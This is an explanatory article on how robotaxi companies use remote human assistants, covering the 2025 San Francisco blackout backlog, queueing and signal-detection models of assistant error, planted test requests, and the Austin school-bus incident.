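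The 96% figure also leaves out how long each stop lasted. A car that blocked a junction for three minutes and one that blocked it for 50 both count as resolved if they drove away by themselves. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations. When city supervisors asked again at a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Given how a stop is defined, the stops total at least 53 hours.

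In early January, Waymo treated the number of stops as confidential. A Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later.

Waymo's own early account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, stressed that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is compatible with the blockages. The software handled most of the junctions well, and slow confirmations at a minority of them were enough to block streets that were already close to gridlock.

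### The city's calls to Waymo

Like the cars, the city's emergency dispatchers had to wait for Waymo's staff. They called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to testimony reported by The Voice of San Francisco. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Lurie as saying afterwards, "They complied." It is unclear how much the call hastened the suspension.

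At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, according to the SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. In its filing, Waymo mentions only two cars that first responders moved by hand, and declines to speculate about the responders' wider experience.

Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. This is a serious weakness, because emergency crews most need to reach a person when many cars are stuck, and the stuck cars were occupying the people who could have helped.

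Waymo's staff also gave two reasons why the company had not stopped the service sooner. Its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress, and PG&E's estimates of when the power would return had been too optimistic.

### A queue with 70 assistants

A short calculation shows how answers can slow down so abruptly. It uses Waymo's figure of 70 assistants on duty, and all the other numbers are assumptions.

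Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds on average. One assistant clears two requests a minute, so 70 clear 140. The Erlang C formula, which engineers developed for telephone exchanges, gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and assistants answer them in order:

average wait = C / (sm − r)

Here s is the number of assistants, m is the number of requests each can clear per minute, and r is the number of requests arriving per minute. C is the probability that every assistant is busy when a new request arrives. It depends on the load a = r/m, the average number of assistants needed at once. If B = (aˢ/s!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aˢ/s!), then C = sB / (s − a + aB).

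| Requests a minute | Share of assistants' time in use | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 86% | 15% | 0.4 seconds |
| 133 | 95% | 57% | 5 seconds |
| 139 | 99% | 93% | 56 seconds |
| 150 | 100% | Nearly certain | Keeps growing |

When requests rise from 120 to 133 a minute, the average wait grows by less than five seconds, but a further rise to 139, less than 5% more, adds almost a minute. A company that watches only the average wait therefore gets little warning of the jump.

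At 150 requests a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After an hour, 600 requests are in the queue, and a new one waits more than four minutes for its turn. Even if the rate then falls back to 133, the backlog shrinks by only seven requests a minute and takes almost an hour and a half to clear.

The real operation is more complicated. Some of the 70 assistants may not have been certified to handle dark traffic lights. But many requests lapse, which shortens the queue, and assistants can work faster, though this tires them and makes them less accurate.

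### When one cause makes every car ask

Shared staffing normally works well because cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose 3,000 cars independently send an average of 100 requests a minute in total. The number will usually be between 80 and 120, and it will exceed 140 in fewer than one minute in 10,000. Seventy assistants can easily cover the whole fleet.

A blackout removes the independence. Suppose each of the 829 cars in the affected area now sends one extra request for every ten minutes it drives. That adds 83 requests a minute, for a total of 183, and 70 assistants can answer only 140. If they deal with the 100 ordinary requests first, they have time for 40 of the extra ones. The backlog grows until the waiting cars, which send nothing new while they stand still, bring the rate of extra requests down to 40. With W as the wait in minutes, this happens when:

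829 / (10 + W) = 40

W is then about 11 minutes, and the queue is stable only because more than 400 of the 829 cars are stopped at any moment.

If the assistants answered every request in order of arrival, a car at an ordinary road closure in Phoenix would also have to wait behind requests about dark traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo told the supervisors that it has since set up a kind of triage for operational problems.

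The order in which cars get answers matters within San Francisco too. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others in images from that evening. An answer doesn't help the second car in a line if the first is still waiting for its own. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated that handling the queue poorly could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo has since confirmed the backlog, but hasn't published enough about its queue for others to test the idea.

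The wait also affects whether a car should ask. In the earlier example of a closed lane, asking is worthwhile only if the car's chance of guessing wrong is above about 2.8% when the wait is half a minute, or about 20% when it is 11 minutes. A car that ignores the length of the queue will keep asking questions that aren't worth the wait, and each one makes other cars wait longer. Unlike at a closed lane, a mistake at a dark junction could cause a crash, so some caution is justified, but designers also have to consider the risk of delaying an ambulance behind the car.

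Waymo wrote that it introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" in its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. A rule that leads to an occasional question from a few dozen cars can lead to hundreds at once from a larger fleet, even if the software is just as good.

### More staff or fewer questions

One remedy is to have more people available. In the example above, Waymo would need at least 92 assistants to keep up with 183 requests a minute, and somewhat more to keep waits short. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for mandatory backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon expert on autonomous vehicles, wanted extra permit conditions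 for fleets above a certain size. Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a bigger problem than the blackout.

Extra staff would help with an overload, but an earthquake might also cut the mobile network, and then assistants couldn't reach the cars. The cars would need a safe way to carry on or get off the road by themselves.

The other remedy relies on the fact that hundreds of cars are sending almost the same request. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars the reason the traffic lights are dark. Cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told the hearing, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). An internal alert now also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

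A regional instruction looks like the better fix for Waymo's problem, since one human decision replaces hundreds of confirmations, but a mistake can also do more harm. During the blackout, police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where the rule for a four-way stop does not apply. An assistant who checked each junction might have noticed the officer. Under a regional instruction, each car has to detect the officer itself, and it should still be able to request help when the scene doesn't match the instruction.

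A company can also reduce the number of cars. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo tracked a storm on 18 November 2026, reduced its fleet beforehand and then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Reducing the fleet probably meant fewer cars got stuck, but neither account gives the number of requests, so we can't tell from the storm whether Waymo's new measures would work in another blackout.

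### When stopping is the hazard

When a robotaxi is in doubt, stopping is usually safe on an empty side street. On a fast road, stopping can put the passenger in more danger than driving on, and at a busy junction it moves the risk to other people. Designers still often treat it as the safe response.

An incident in Wuhan, China, shows the danger of stopping on fast roads. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze at the same time, some on overpasses and elevated roads, according to Gioino's *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). The stoppages began at 8:57 pm, when a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police reported no injuries, but videos appeared to show other vehicles rear-ending some of the stationary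 cars, according to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

Passengers also struggled to reach a person. One man sat in a car in the middle of a ring road for nearly two hours while trucks passed on both sides. His video showed the car's help line repeatedly hanging up on him, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. A journalist quoted in Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* reported that another passenger needed 30 minutes to get through to customer service. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for autonomous driving.

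The cause differed from San Francisco's, since there is no evidence that the cars in Wuhan were waiting for answers. But in both cities a single fault stopped many cars at once and overloaded the lines to the people who might have helped. A company that plans for one stopped car at a time will be short of assistants, phone staff and recovery crews simultaneously.

### Reaching a person from outside the car

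In March 2026, a Waymo car near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, stopped sideways across the road while attempting a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Bystanders in the street needed to reach Waymo's staff, but they shouted at the car to move, which had no effect.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* uses a bystander's video to reconstruct what happened next. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a QR code on the side of the car to contact Waymo. It took about 30 seconds to get into the car, and nearly a minute more to switch off the automated driving system and drive the car to a nearby car park. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance crew had already looked for another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences.

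The officer followed the procedure that Waymo teaches first responders, and it worked fairly quickly. But it required an officer who knew the procedure and had a phone and a free hand during an emergency. An assistant doesn't see an ambulance unless the car sends a request about it, so people outside the car need their own way to contact an assistant.

Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever a driverless vehicle is on a public road. Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. Officials near a vehicle must also be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds through a two-way voice link. At the March hearing, supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30-second limit with the wait of nearly an hour during the blackout.

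The rule should prevent another 53-minute hold if companies keep enough staff on the line when demand is high. If the same staff handle both these calls and requests from cars, a surge of requests could still delay the calls. Even after someone answers, the car still has to be moved, and in Austin getting into the car and moving it took most of the time. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from cars waiting at dark traffic lights.

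The state's new reports on immobilised vehicles will record whether several cars from one company stopped at once and whether they blocked an emergency vehicle. But they would omit stops that ended with the car driving on, which made up more than 96% of stops during the blackout.

### A larger fleet and an old staffing figure

Waymo's fleet has grown since the company told Markey about its 70 assistants and 3,000 vehicles. A June 2026 letter from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, lists 3,871 units in a recall of Waymo's fifth-generation system alone. Two further recalls reported on 30 November cover 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, which appears to be the entire fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Weekly rides have risen from over 400,000 to more than half a million (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than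 humans*).

Waymo has not published a newer staffing figure. At the March hearing, it declined to give the ratio of remote staff to vehicles or to say when it would increase its capacity. In its earlier letter to Markey, it had listed such ratios among its trade secrets, but the letter included both numbers needed to calculate one.

If 70 assistants were still on duty, each would now cover about 64 vehicles instead of 43. Their workload would be unchanged only if each vehicle sent a third fewer requests. That is possible if requests per mile have kept falling. Waymo also says its staffing will follow demand. But these figures are averages over ordinary days, and a fleet that rarely requests help can still overwhelm its assistants during a citywide blackout.

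## The person answering: workload, error and approval by habit

Waymo's assistants usually spend seconds on each car before taking the next, but none of the seven companies has told Senator Markey how many requests one person answers in a day. If 70 assistants share 120 requests a minute, as in the earlier queueing example, each answers about 100 an hour, which is roughly 800 in a nine-hour shift with an hour of breaks. The real number may be much lower, but the job is still a long series of small decisions.

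People doing this work can make mistakes because they have only just started looking at an unfamiliar street. They can also stop looking carefully because the last few hundred requests were fine.

### Shifts, training and checks

According to Interiano, Aurora's assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts three or four days a week because its trucks run around the clock. The other companies that gave their hours have shorter shifts. The table summarizes what the seven companies told Markey.

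| Company | Shift, including breaks | Breaks | How the company checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | Recorded sessions, performance metrics |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours | 80 minutes in total | Live observation, screen recordings, a database of answers |
| Motional | Not published | Not published | Successful completion, time to connect and resolve a request |
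| Nuro | Not published | Not published | Monitoring and audits |
| Tesla | About 8½ hours | 60 minutes in total | Random audits by trained leads |
| Waymo | 9 hours in its examples | Whenever an assistant logs out | Correctness, handling time, reviews of sampled requests |
| Zoox | Not published | Lunch and regular breaks | Tests, audits and live supervision |

May Mobility says its shifts last 7 hours 45 minutes, excluding a half-hour lunch. Its staff take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, the most specific rule in the letters. Before each shift they confirm that they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they are fit to work. Waymo leaves more to its assistants, who can log out when they are tired, and the system then passes their requests to someone else.

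Twelve hours is a long time to stay alert, especially at night. Aurora offers training on fatigue and does not penalise staff who report that they are too tired to work. It also records every session under the assistant's ID, so it could compare errors in the second and eleventh hours of a shift, but it has not published such a comparison.

The training looks fairly thorough as described. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's trainees assist live vehicles on private roads before moving to public ones. Waymo screens applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and its assistants must recertify every six months. Its most senior staff, all in the United States, form a separate team that responds to collisions and talks to the police.

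The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that Waymo's assistants in the Philippines hold local driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. How much the licence matters depends on the request. An assistant can check whether a back seat is dirty without an American licence, but one who tells a car whether it may pass a school bus has to know the American rule. A certificate for that type of request could require a test on the rule, which a general driving test may not cover. No federal standard covers assistants' licences or training, so the companies largely decide what an assistant must know.

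### Arriving cold

A driver who reaches a blocked junction has already been watching the street for a few minutes. A remote assistant first sees it when the request arrives, and has to work out where the car is, what is moving and what the car is trying to do. Psychologists use the term situation awareness for knowing what is around you, what it means and what will probably happen next.

*Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that existing accounts of situation awareness in driving don't fit someone outside the vehicle, who can't, for example, feel the car brake. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) studied what people notice on a screen by showing ten participants eight driving videos from four types of road. When each video stopped,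 the participants described what was happening and what could happen next. The resulting catalogue of what they mentioned is useful for designing tests, but ten people are too few to estimate how often remote assistants miss something.

More video doesn't necessarily help. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants showed worse situation awareness when they had a rear-view feed as well as the front camera. Watching the rear view may have left them too little time for the front one. In another experiment, people made faster and more accurate choices when they watched 360-degree video in a headset instead of on a screen.

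A narrow question makes it easier for an assistant to help a car they haven't been watching, because they know where to look. An assistant checking whether the back seat is empty can ignore the traffic, but one approving a manoeuvre needs to understand most of the scene. They have to build that understanding again for every new car.

### Experiments on remote assistance

In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) tested 37 volunteers on a task close to real remote assistance. A simulated shuttle bus stopped at a city junction because it could not receive the traffic-light signal. Each participant watched the oncoming traffic, waited for a gap and pressed a button to start a left turn, repeating this for 24 turns in total. Half the turns took place in fog that cut visibility to 25 metres, and in half of them the screen used sensor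 data to show boxes around the other road users.

In fog without the boxes, participants rated their mental workload at 17.6 on a scale from 1 to 21 and had about 0.41 collisions per turn. With the boxes, workload fell to 12.5 and collisions fell to 0.11, the same as the clear-weather average. (The paper defines the collision rate as a percentage of trials, but some of its values exceed one, so the rate appears to be a count of collisions.) The three camera perspectives made little difference overall.

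These numbers don't predict how often assisted robotaxis crash, because the participants weren't professionals, nobody got hurt when they chose badly, and they decided when it was safe to cross, which Waymo leaves to the onboard system. The comparison between conditions is more informative. When the same people could see less, they had to work harder and still made more mistakes, and better information removed most of the difference. *Improving road user perception in adverse weather* (Schrank, Wilbrink and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment with 34 participants, also found that highlighting road users reduced collisions, particularly in fog.

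*Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit. Its 114 participants watched videos of seven situations in which a car had stopped and needed help. Some saw boxes around road users, some saw the road users coloured in, some saw both, and a control group saw neither. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness, trust or how well they felt they understood the car. However, these participants only watched and filled in questionnaires, whereas Schrank's had to pick out traffic through fog and act on what they saw. Highlighting probably helps most when something is hard to see.

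Other experiments compare ways of giving the car an answer. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, had 23 participants guide cars past road works with up to four requests open at once, a heavier load than at Waymo, where assistants handle one car at a time. *Designing Remote Assistance Interfaces for Automated Vehicles* measured how long people took to complete a request but left the quality of their decisions for future work. This omission is significant because people can finish a request fastest by approving the proposed plan without looking at it.

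### When the machine is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion in place of one's own judgement. Brandt and colleagues, drawing on a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey, define the closely related idea of complacency as a person's attitude towards their responsibility to supervise an automated system. Even a diligent person can become complacent, because after 300 good plans it is reasonable to expect the next one to be good.

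Some of the concern about complacency applies to people who watch a machine for a long time. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, links it to remote safety driving, where a person must react quickly to a misbehaving vehicle after a long period of inactivity. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), participants continuously monitored ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards, and signals they could feel improved their awareness without adding to their workload. Robotaxi assistants don't watch continuously, so they are less likely to stop paying attention while nothing happens.

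Their work is closer to that of an airport security officer, who checks bag after bag and almost never finds a weapon. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low prevalence effect. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* cites work by Wolfe and colleagues on the effect and includes medical images and airport baggage among its examples. As its title indicates, the effect occurs even when a road hazard is highly dangerous.

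*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people searching baggage images detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They look at fewer objects in each image and decide more quickly that there is no target. They also raise fewer false alarms, so they have become less willing to report a target. The effect tends to grow as targets become rarer, according to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*.

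None of these studies tested remote assistants. An assistant may have only one plan to judge, rather than a bag of jumbled objects to search. Waymo's cars also send many questions that have no usual answer, such as which lane a set of cones closes. The evidence applies best to requests for approval, where "yes" is nearly always right.

A simple model from signal detection theory shows how an attentive person can miss most bad plans. The assistant scores each plan by how bad it looks and refuses those that score above some threshold. Some good plans look odd, and some bad ones look normal. Assume that the scores of good plans and bad plans follow bell curves of the same width, and that the average bad plan scores two standard deviations higher than the average good one.

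If half of the plans are bad, the threshold that gives the fewest errors is midway between the two averages. The assistant then catches 84% of the bad plans and wrongly refuses 16% of the good ones. If only 2% are bad, refusing 16% of the good plans would cause far too many errors, so the best threshold rises by:

ln(0.98 / 0.02) / 2 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

The assistant now catches only 17% of the bad plans, although their eyesight and attention haven't changed. This is the best they can do if every error counts equally. If approving a bad plan is 49 times as bad as refusing a good one, the best threshold is back in the middle. So whether a high approval rate is a problem depends partly on how much damage a bad plan can do.

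### What an approval rate hides

The table shows how five assistants would handle 1,000 approval requests, 20 of which should be refused. The last two assistants use the thresholds from the signal detection example.

| Assistant | Approvals | Bad plans caught | Good plans refused | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 980 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Approves everything without looking | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
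| Refuses 20 at random | 980 | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 | 96% |
| Looks, and uses the middle threshold | 828 | 17 | 155 | 84% |
| Looks, and uses the higher threshold | 995 | 3 | 2 | 98% |

The perfect assistant and the one who refuses at random both have an approval rate of 98%. The one who never looks has a rate of 100%, but a difference of two percentage points could also come from an easier week, so you can't tell from either rate whether the assistant is looking.

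The share of correct answers is not a much better measure. Someone who approves every plan without looking scores 98%, well above the assistant who catches 17 of the 20 bad plans. Waymo hasn't explained how it calculates its correctness score. If it only counts right answers, it may rank people who don't look above people who catch bad plans. To avoid this, Waymo would have to score answers on bad plans separately.

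Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Doctors who see many irrelevant warnings may start to dismiss them all, a habit called alert fatigue. But a doctor who overrides 90% of warnings could be ignoring them, or could be right every time if 90% of them are irrelevant. Likewise, a high approval rate for an AI coding agent's requests doesn't by itself show whether people are approving them by habit or after careful review.

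Reviewing a sample of ordinary requests is a slow way to learn how an assistant handles bad plans. If a team lead checks 50 of an assistant's approvals each month, the sample will contain about one bad plan. At that rate, it would take almost five years to see how the assistant handled 59 bad plans.

### Planted requests

A company can get an answer much sooner by planting requests it knows deserve refusal. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

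The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If an assistant misses a share m of bad plans, the chance that they catch n planted ones in a row is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

If the miss rate m is 5%, the chance of catching 59 planted requests in a row is 4.8%. So if an assistant catches all 59, the company can conclude with 95% confidence that the assistant's miss rate is below 5%. If the assistant misses one, the same conclusion requires 93 planted requests. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% requires 299 with no misses.

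However, assistants should not have to catch all 59 planted requests to keep their jobs. An assistant who misses only 2% of bad plans has about a 30% chance of catching all 59, so about seven in ten such assistants would fail. It makes more sense to estimate each person's miss rate over several months and look for people who are clearly worse than their colleagues.

A company can also pool the results. If 59 assistants get one planted request each and all of them catch it, the company learns that the team as a whole misses few bad plans, but almost nothing about any one assistant. The pooled figure would still suit a regulator, who mainly needs to know how often a bad plan gets past the operations centre.

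Someone who refuses everything would catch every planted request, so the company also has to count wrong refusals of good plans. The planted requests have to look live, because assistants would soon notice a sunny street on a rainy evening. They also have to vary in difficulty, because an obviously bad plan, such as driving into a lake, would expose only the people who aren't looking at all. Waymo could build planted requests from the recordings it uses in training, with no car waiting for the answer.

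If one request in 100 is planted, an assistant who answers 800 a shift will see 59 of them in about a week and a half of work. Planted requests take time away from real cars, so a company should pause them when a queue builds up.

Planted requests may also improve people's performance, because they make bad plans more common. Adding 89 of them to every 1,000 ordinary requests would raise the share of bad plans from 2% to 10%. In the signal detection example, assistants using the threshold with the fewest errors would then catch 46% of bad plans instead of 17%. They would also wrongly refuse about 18 good plans per 1,000 instead of two, and have about 9% more work. That could be worthwhile for manoeuvres that might hurt someone, but probably not for parking.

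Zoox told Markey that it regularly tests its assistants' performance but did not describe the tests. None of the seven letters mentions mixing test requests in with live ones.

### Speed, scoring and punishment

Waymo and Motional both measure how long their assistants take to answer. This is reasonable, since a slow answer can leave a car blocking a lane. But timing assistants also makes approval more attractive, because approving a plan may take one click, while refusing it may require the assistant to suggest another.

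If a careful look takes 20 seconds and a glance takes five, glancing saves more than three hours over 800 requests. The company can see the time saved on every request, but it sees mistakes only in the requests it reviews. If an assistant approves 20 bad plans per 1,000 requests and team leads review 5% of the answers, they will notice about one of the 20. Assistants also know that the onboard system can refuse an unsafe suggestion, so a hasty "yes" may seem harmless.

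In the fog experiment, Schrank and colleagues report that quicker decisions went with more collisions, and advise against time limits for remote assistants. The evidence for this advice is weaker than that suggests. Participants took about five seconds longer and had fewer collisions when they saw the boxes, but the boxes also gave them better information, so the extra time may not have been what helped. Participants also decided faster with one camera perspective than with another, without a significant change in collisions. Avoiding time limits is still sensible for approvals that could put someone at risk.

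Waymo assistants who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain. This rule should encourage care, but its effect depends on which mistakes the company notices. A wrong refusal that leaves a car stuck is obvious within minutes, while a wrong approval often has no visible result because the car gets through anyway. If Waymo mostly punishes the errors it can see, it may be encouraging assistants to approve requests. Strict punishment can also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes.

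Aurora and May Mobility describe a gentler approach. Aurora investigates how an error happened and may then change its tools or procedures. May Mobility turns poorly handled requests into training simulations and counsels the assistant, who can lose the job if the problem persists. These policies make it easier to learn from mistakes that someone has noticed.

Scoring could also give extra credit for catching bad plans. In a laboratory search task, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when rewards were equal. But when rewards and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger. A bonus would therefore probably help but not solve the problem, and a badly designed one would lead people to refuse good plans.

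### The companies' case

The companies say they manage fatigue and error through short tasks, breaks, training and audits. Waymo says its system keeps interactions short and lets assistants stop easily. This is a good answer to the worry about people staring at a quiet screen for hours, and the breaks should reduce fatigue.

The argument for short tasks is less convincing when the problem is approval by habit. Security officers also make short decisions, yet the low prevalence effect occurs in their work. Shorter tasks may even lead an assistant to say "yes" more times in an hour. Variety could help, since an assistant who checks for litter, marks a closed lane and then judges a path is less likely to answer by habit. Certification by request type reduces that variety if it leaves some people with only one or two kinds of question.

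The audits mostly check whether staff follow procedures, but an assistant can follow every procedure and still miss a bad plan. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at one of Waymo's operations centres, watching training and daily work. Waymo says the audit confirmed that its policies and practices followed the AVSC's best practice. The other companies reported less outside scrutiny.

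No company has published an error rate for its assistants. When Markey asked about crashes and near misses linked to remote help, Motional reported none, Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports. A federal investigation revealed one case of an assistant's wrong answer, about a school bus in Austin.

Even a complete list of crashes would be a poor measure of how often assistants are wrong, because a bad approval usually does no harm if the onboard system catches it or the street happens to be clear. Waymo's scoring must already produce some figure for correctness. But if 2% of its cars' plans should be refused and every answer counts equally, an assistant who approved every plan would score 98%.

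## What the car does with the answer

An assistant's mistake does harm only if the car acts on it. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, every company claimed that its system would ignore dangerous advice, but a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

### What the companies promise

The companies describe the onboard check in slightly different words. Interiano says Aurora's trucks act on a suggestion "only if and when" they can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's system must approve every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. It also blocks expired commands, which should stop some stale answers. Motional's cars evaluate their surroundings again when they act, and won't proceed if an object is in the planned path. Nuro designed its system to override any input that could create a safety risk, and Zoox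 says its cars would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". Waymo says its system refuses unsafe path suggestions, and that it tests this in every software release cycle.

Tesla makes no such promise in its published letter, which describes only the speed limits and connection checks of its "safety envelope". A bad command could satisfy all of them. So unless Tesla told Markey's staff more in private, the finding is accurate for six of the seven companies.

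Waymo's letter to Markey gives an example in which the check delayed the car's response to an answer. An assistant suggested a route, but the system had detected a cyclist about to enter it, so the car waited. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the assistant suggested merging back into the lane, and the car did so.

The companies haven't published how their checks work, but the principle for checking a path is simple. The software predicts where each road user will be over the next few seconds and compares this with where the car would be on that path, regardless of why the assistant chose it. If a cyclist will reach a narrow gap in five seconds and the car needs eight to get through it, the car waits.

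None of the seven letters states how often a car has refused or delayed advice, so outsiders can't tell whether the check regularly catches mistakes or is almost never needed.

### A school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence of events for the best-documented wrong answer. It comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate.

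At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two driver's-side stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped.

An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the answer came, a fourth car passed the bus in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

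The car responded correctly at first, then wrongly drove on just after it received the answer. It might have driven on without the answer, though. Waymo had issued a recall in December 2025 because its software could let a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping for it.

The reason the assistant said "No" is still unknown. The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. The agency has also added a similar incident from 25 March 2026 to the investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

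Neither a foreign driving licence nor outdated information from a slow connection seems likely to explain the assistant's wrong answer, though Markey's office asked about both. The assistant was in Michigan, and the staff with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The stop arms were out both when the car sent its question and when it drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second would not have made a correct "No" wrong. A poor picture could have misled the assistant, but the NTSB hasn't described what was on the screen.

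### The other school bus incidents

Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents known to the road safety regulator NHTSA happened after that. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened a new investigation of 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

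The exchange with an assistant is public only for 12 January, so we don't know how many of the other cars asked a person, how many got a wrong answer, and how many drove on without asking. The remedy depends on which of these happened, since better software for recognizing stop arms won't correct a person's mistaken "No" unless the car can also treat that answer as possibly wrong.

Waymo's Mauricio Peña said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). But Koopman mentions a rough calculation that Waymo commits perhaps ten times as many school bus violations as human drivers. Neither has shown the figures behind the comparison. Five other vehicles passed the same bus on East Oltorf Street, so human drivers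 do this too, but one bus on one morning isn't enough to estimate a rate.

### Answers the car can test

Waymo specifically promises that its cars will refuse unsafe *paths*. The assistant in Austin answered a factual question, whether the signals were active, rather than suggesting a path. The car had asked because its sensors and software had not determined this, and it had only those same sensors and software to check the answer.

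The onboard check may have worked as Waymo intended. After the "No", the system could still test whether anyone was in the road ahead, and apparently nobody was, but it had no comparable test for whether the law allowed it to go.

The table applies this distinction to some typical answers.

| Answer | What the car can test | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Take this path around the truck" | Whether anything is in the path or about to enter it | Whether the path breaks a rule the software hasn't recognized |
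| "The right-hand lane is closed" | Whether the other lanes are clear | Whether the lane is really closed |
| "The light is green" | Whether cross traffic is coming | The colour of the light |
| "The bus's signals are off" | Whether anyone is in the road | Whether children may be about to cross |

Some answers need little testing because a mistake would do little harm. If an assistant wrongly says that a lane is closed, the car takes a short detour. If the assistant in Austin had wrongly answered "Yes" about a parked bus, the car would have waited for no reason. A sensible check would be stricter with answers that allow a car to stop being careful, because mistakes in those are dangerous.

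The car needs to combine the assistant's answer with what it already believed, giving less weight to whichever is wrong more often. Asking would be pointless if the car refused every answer that contradicted its best guess, but if it treated every answer as fact, it would repeat every human mistake that its sensors couldn't detect.

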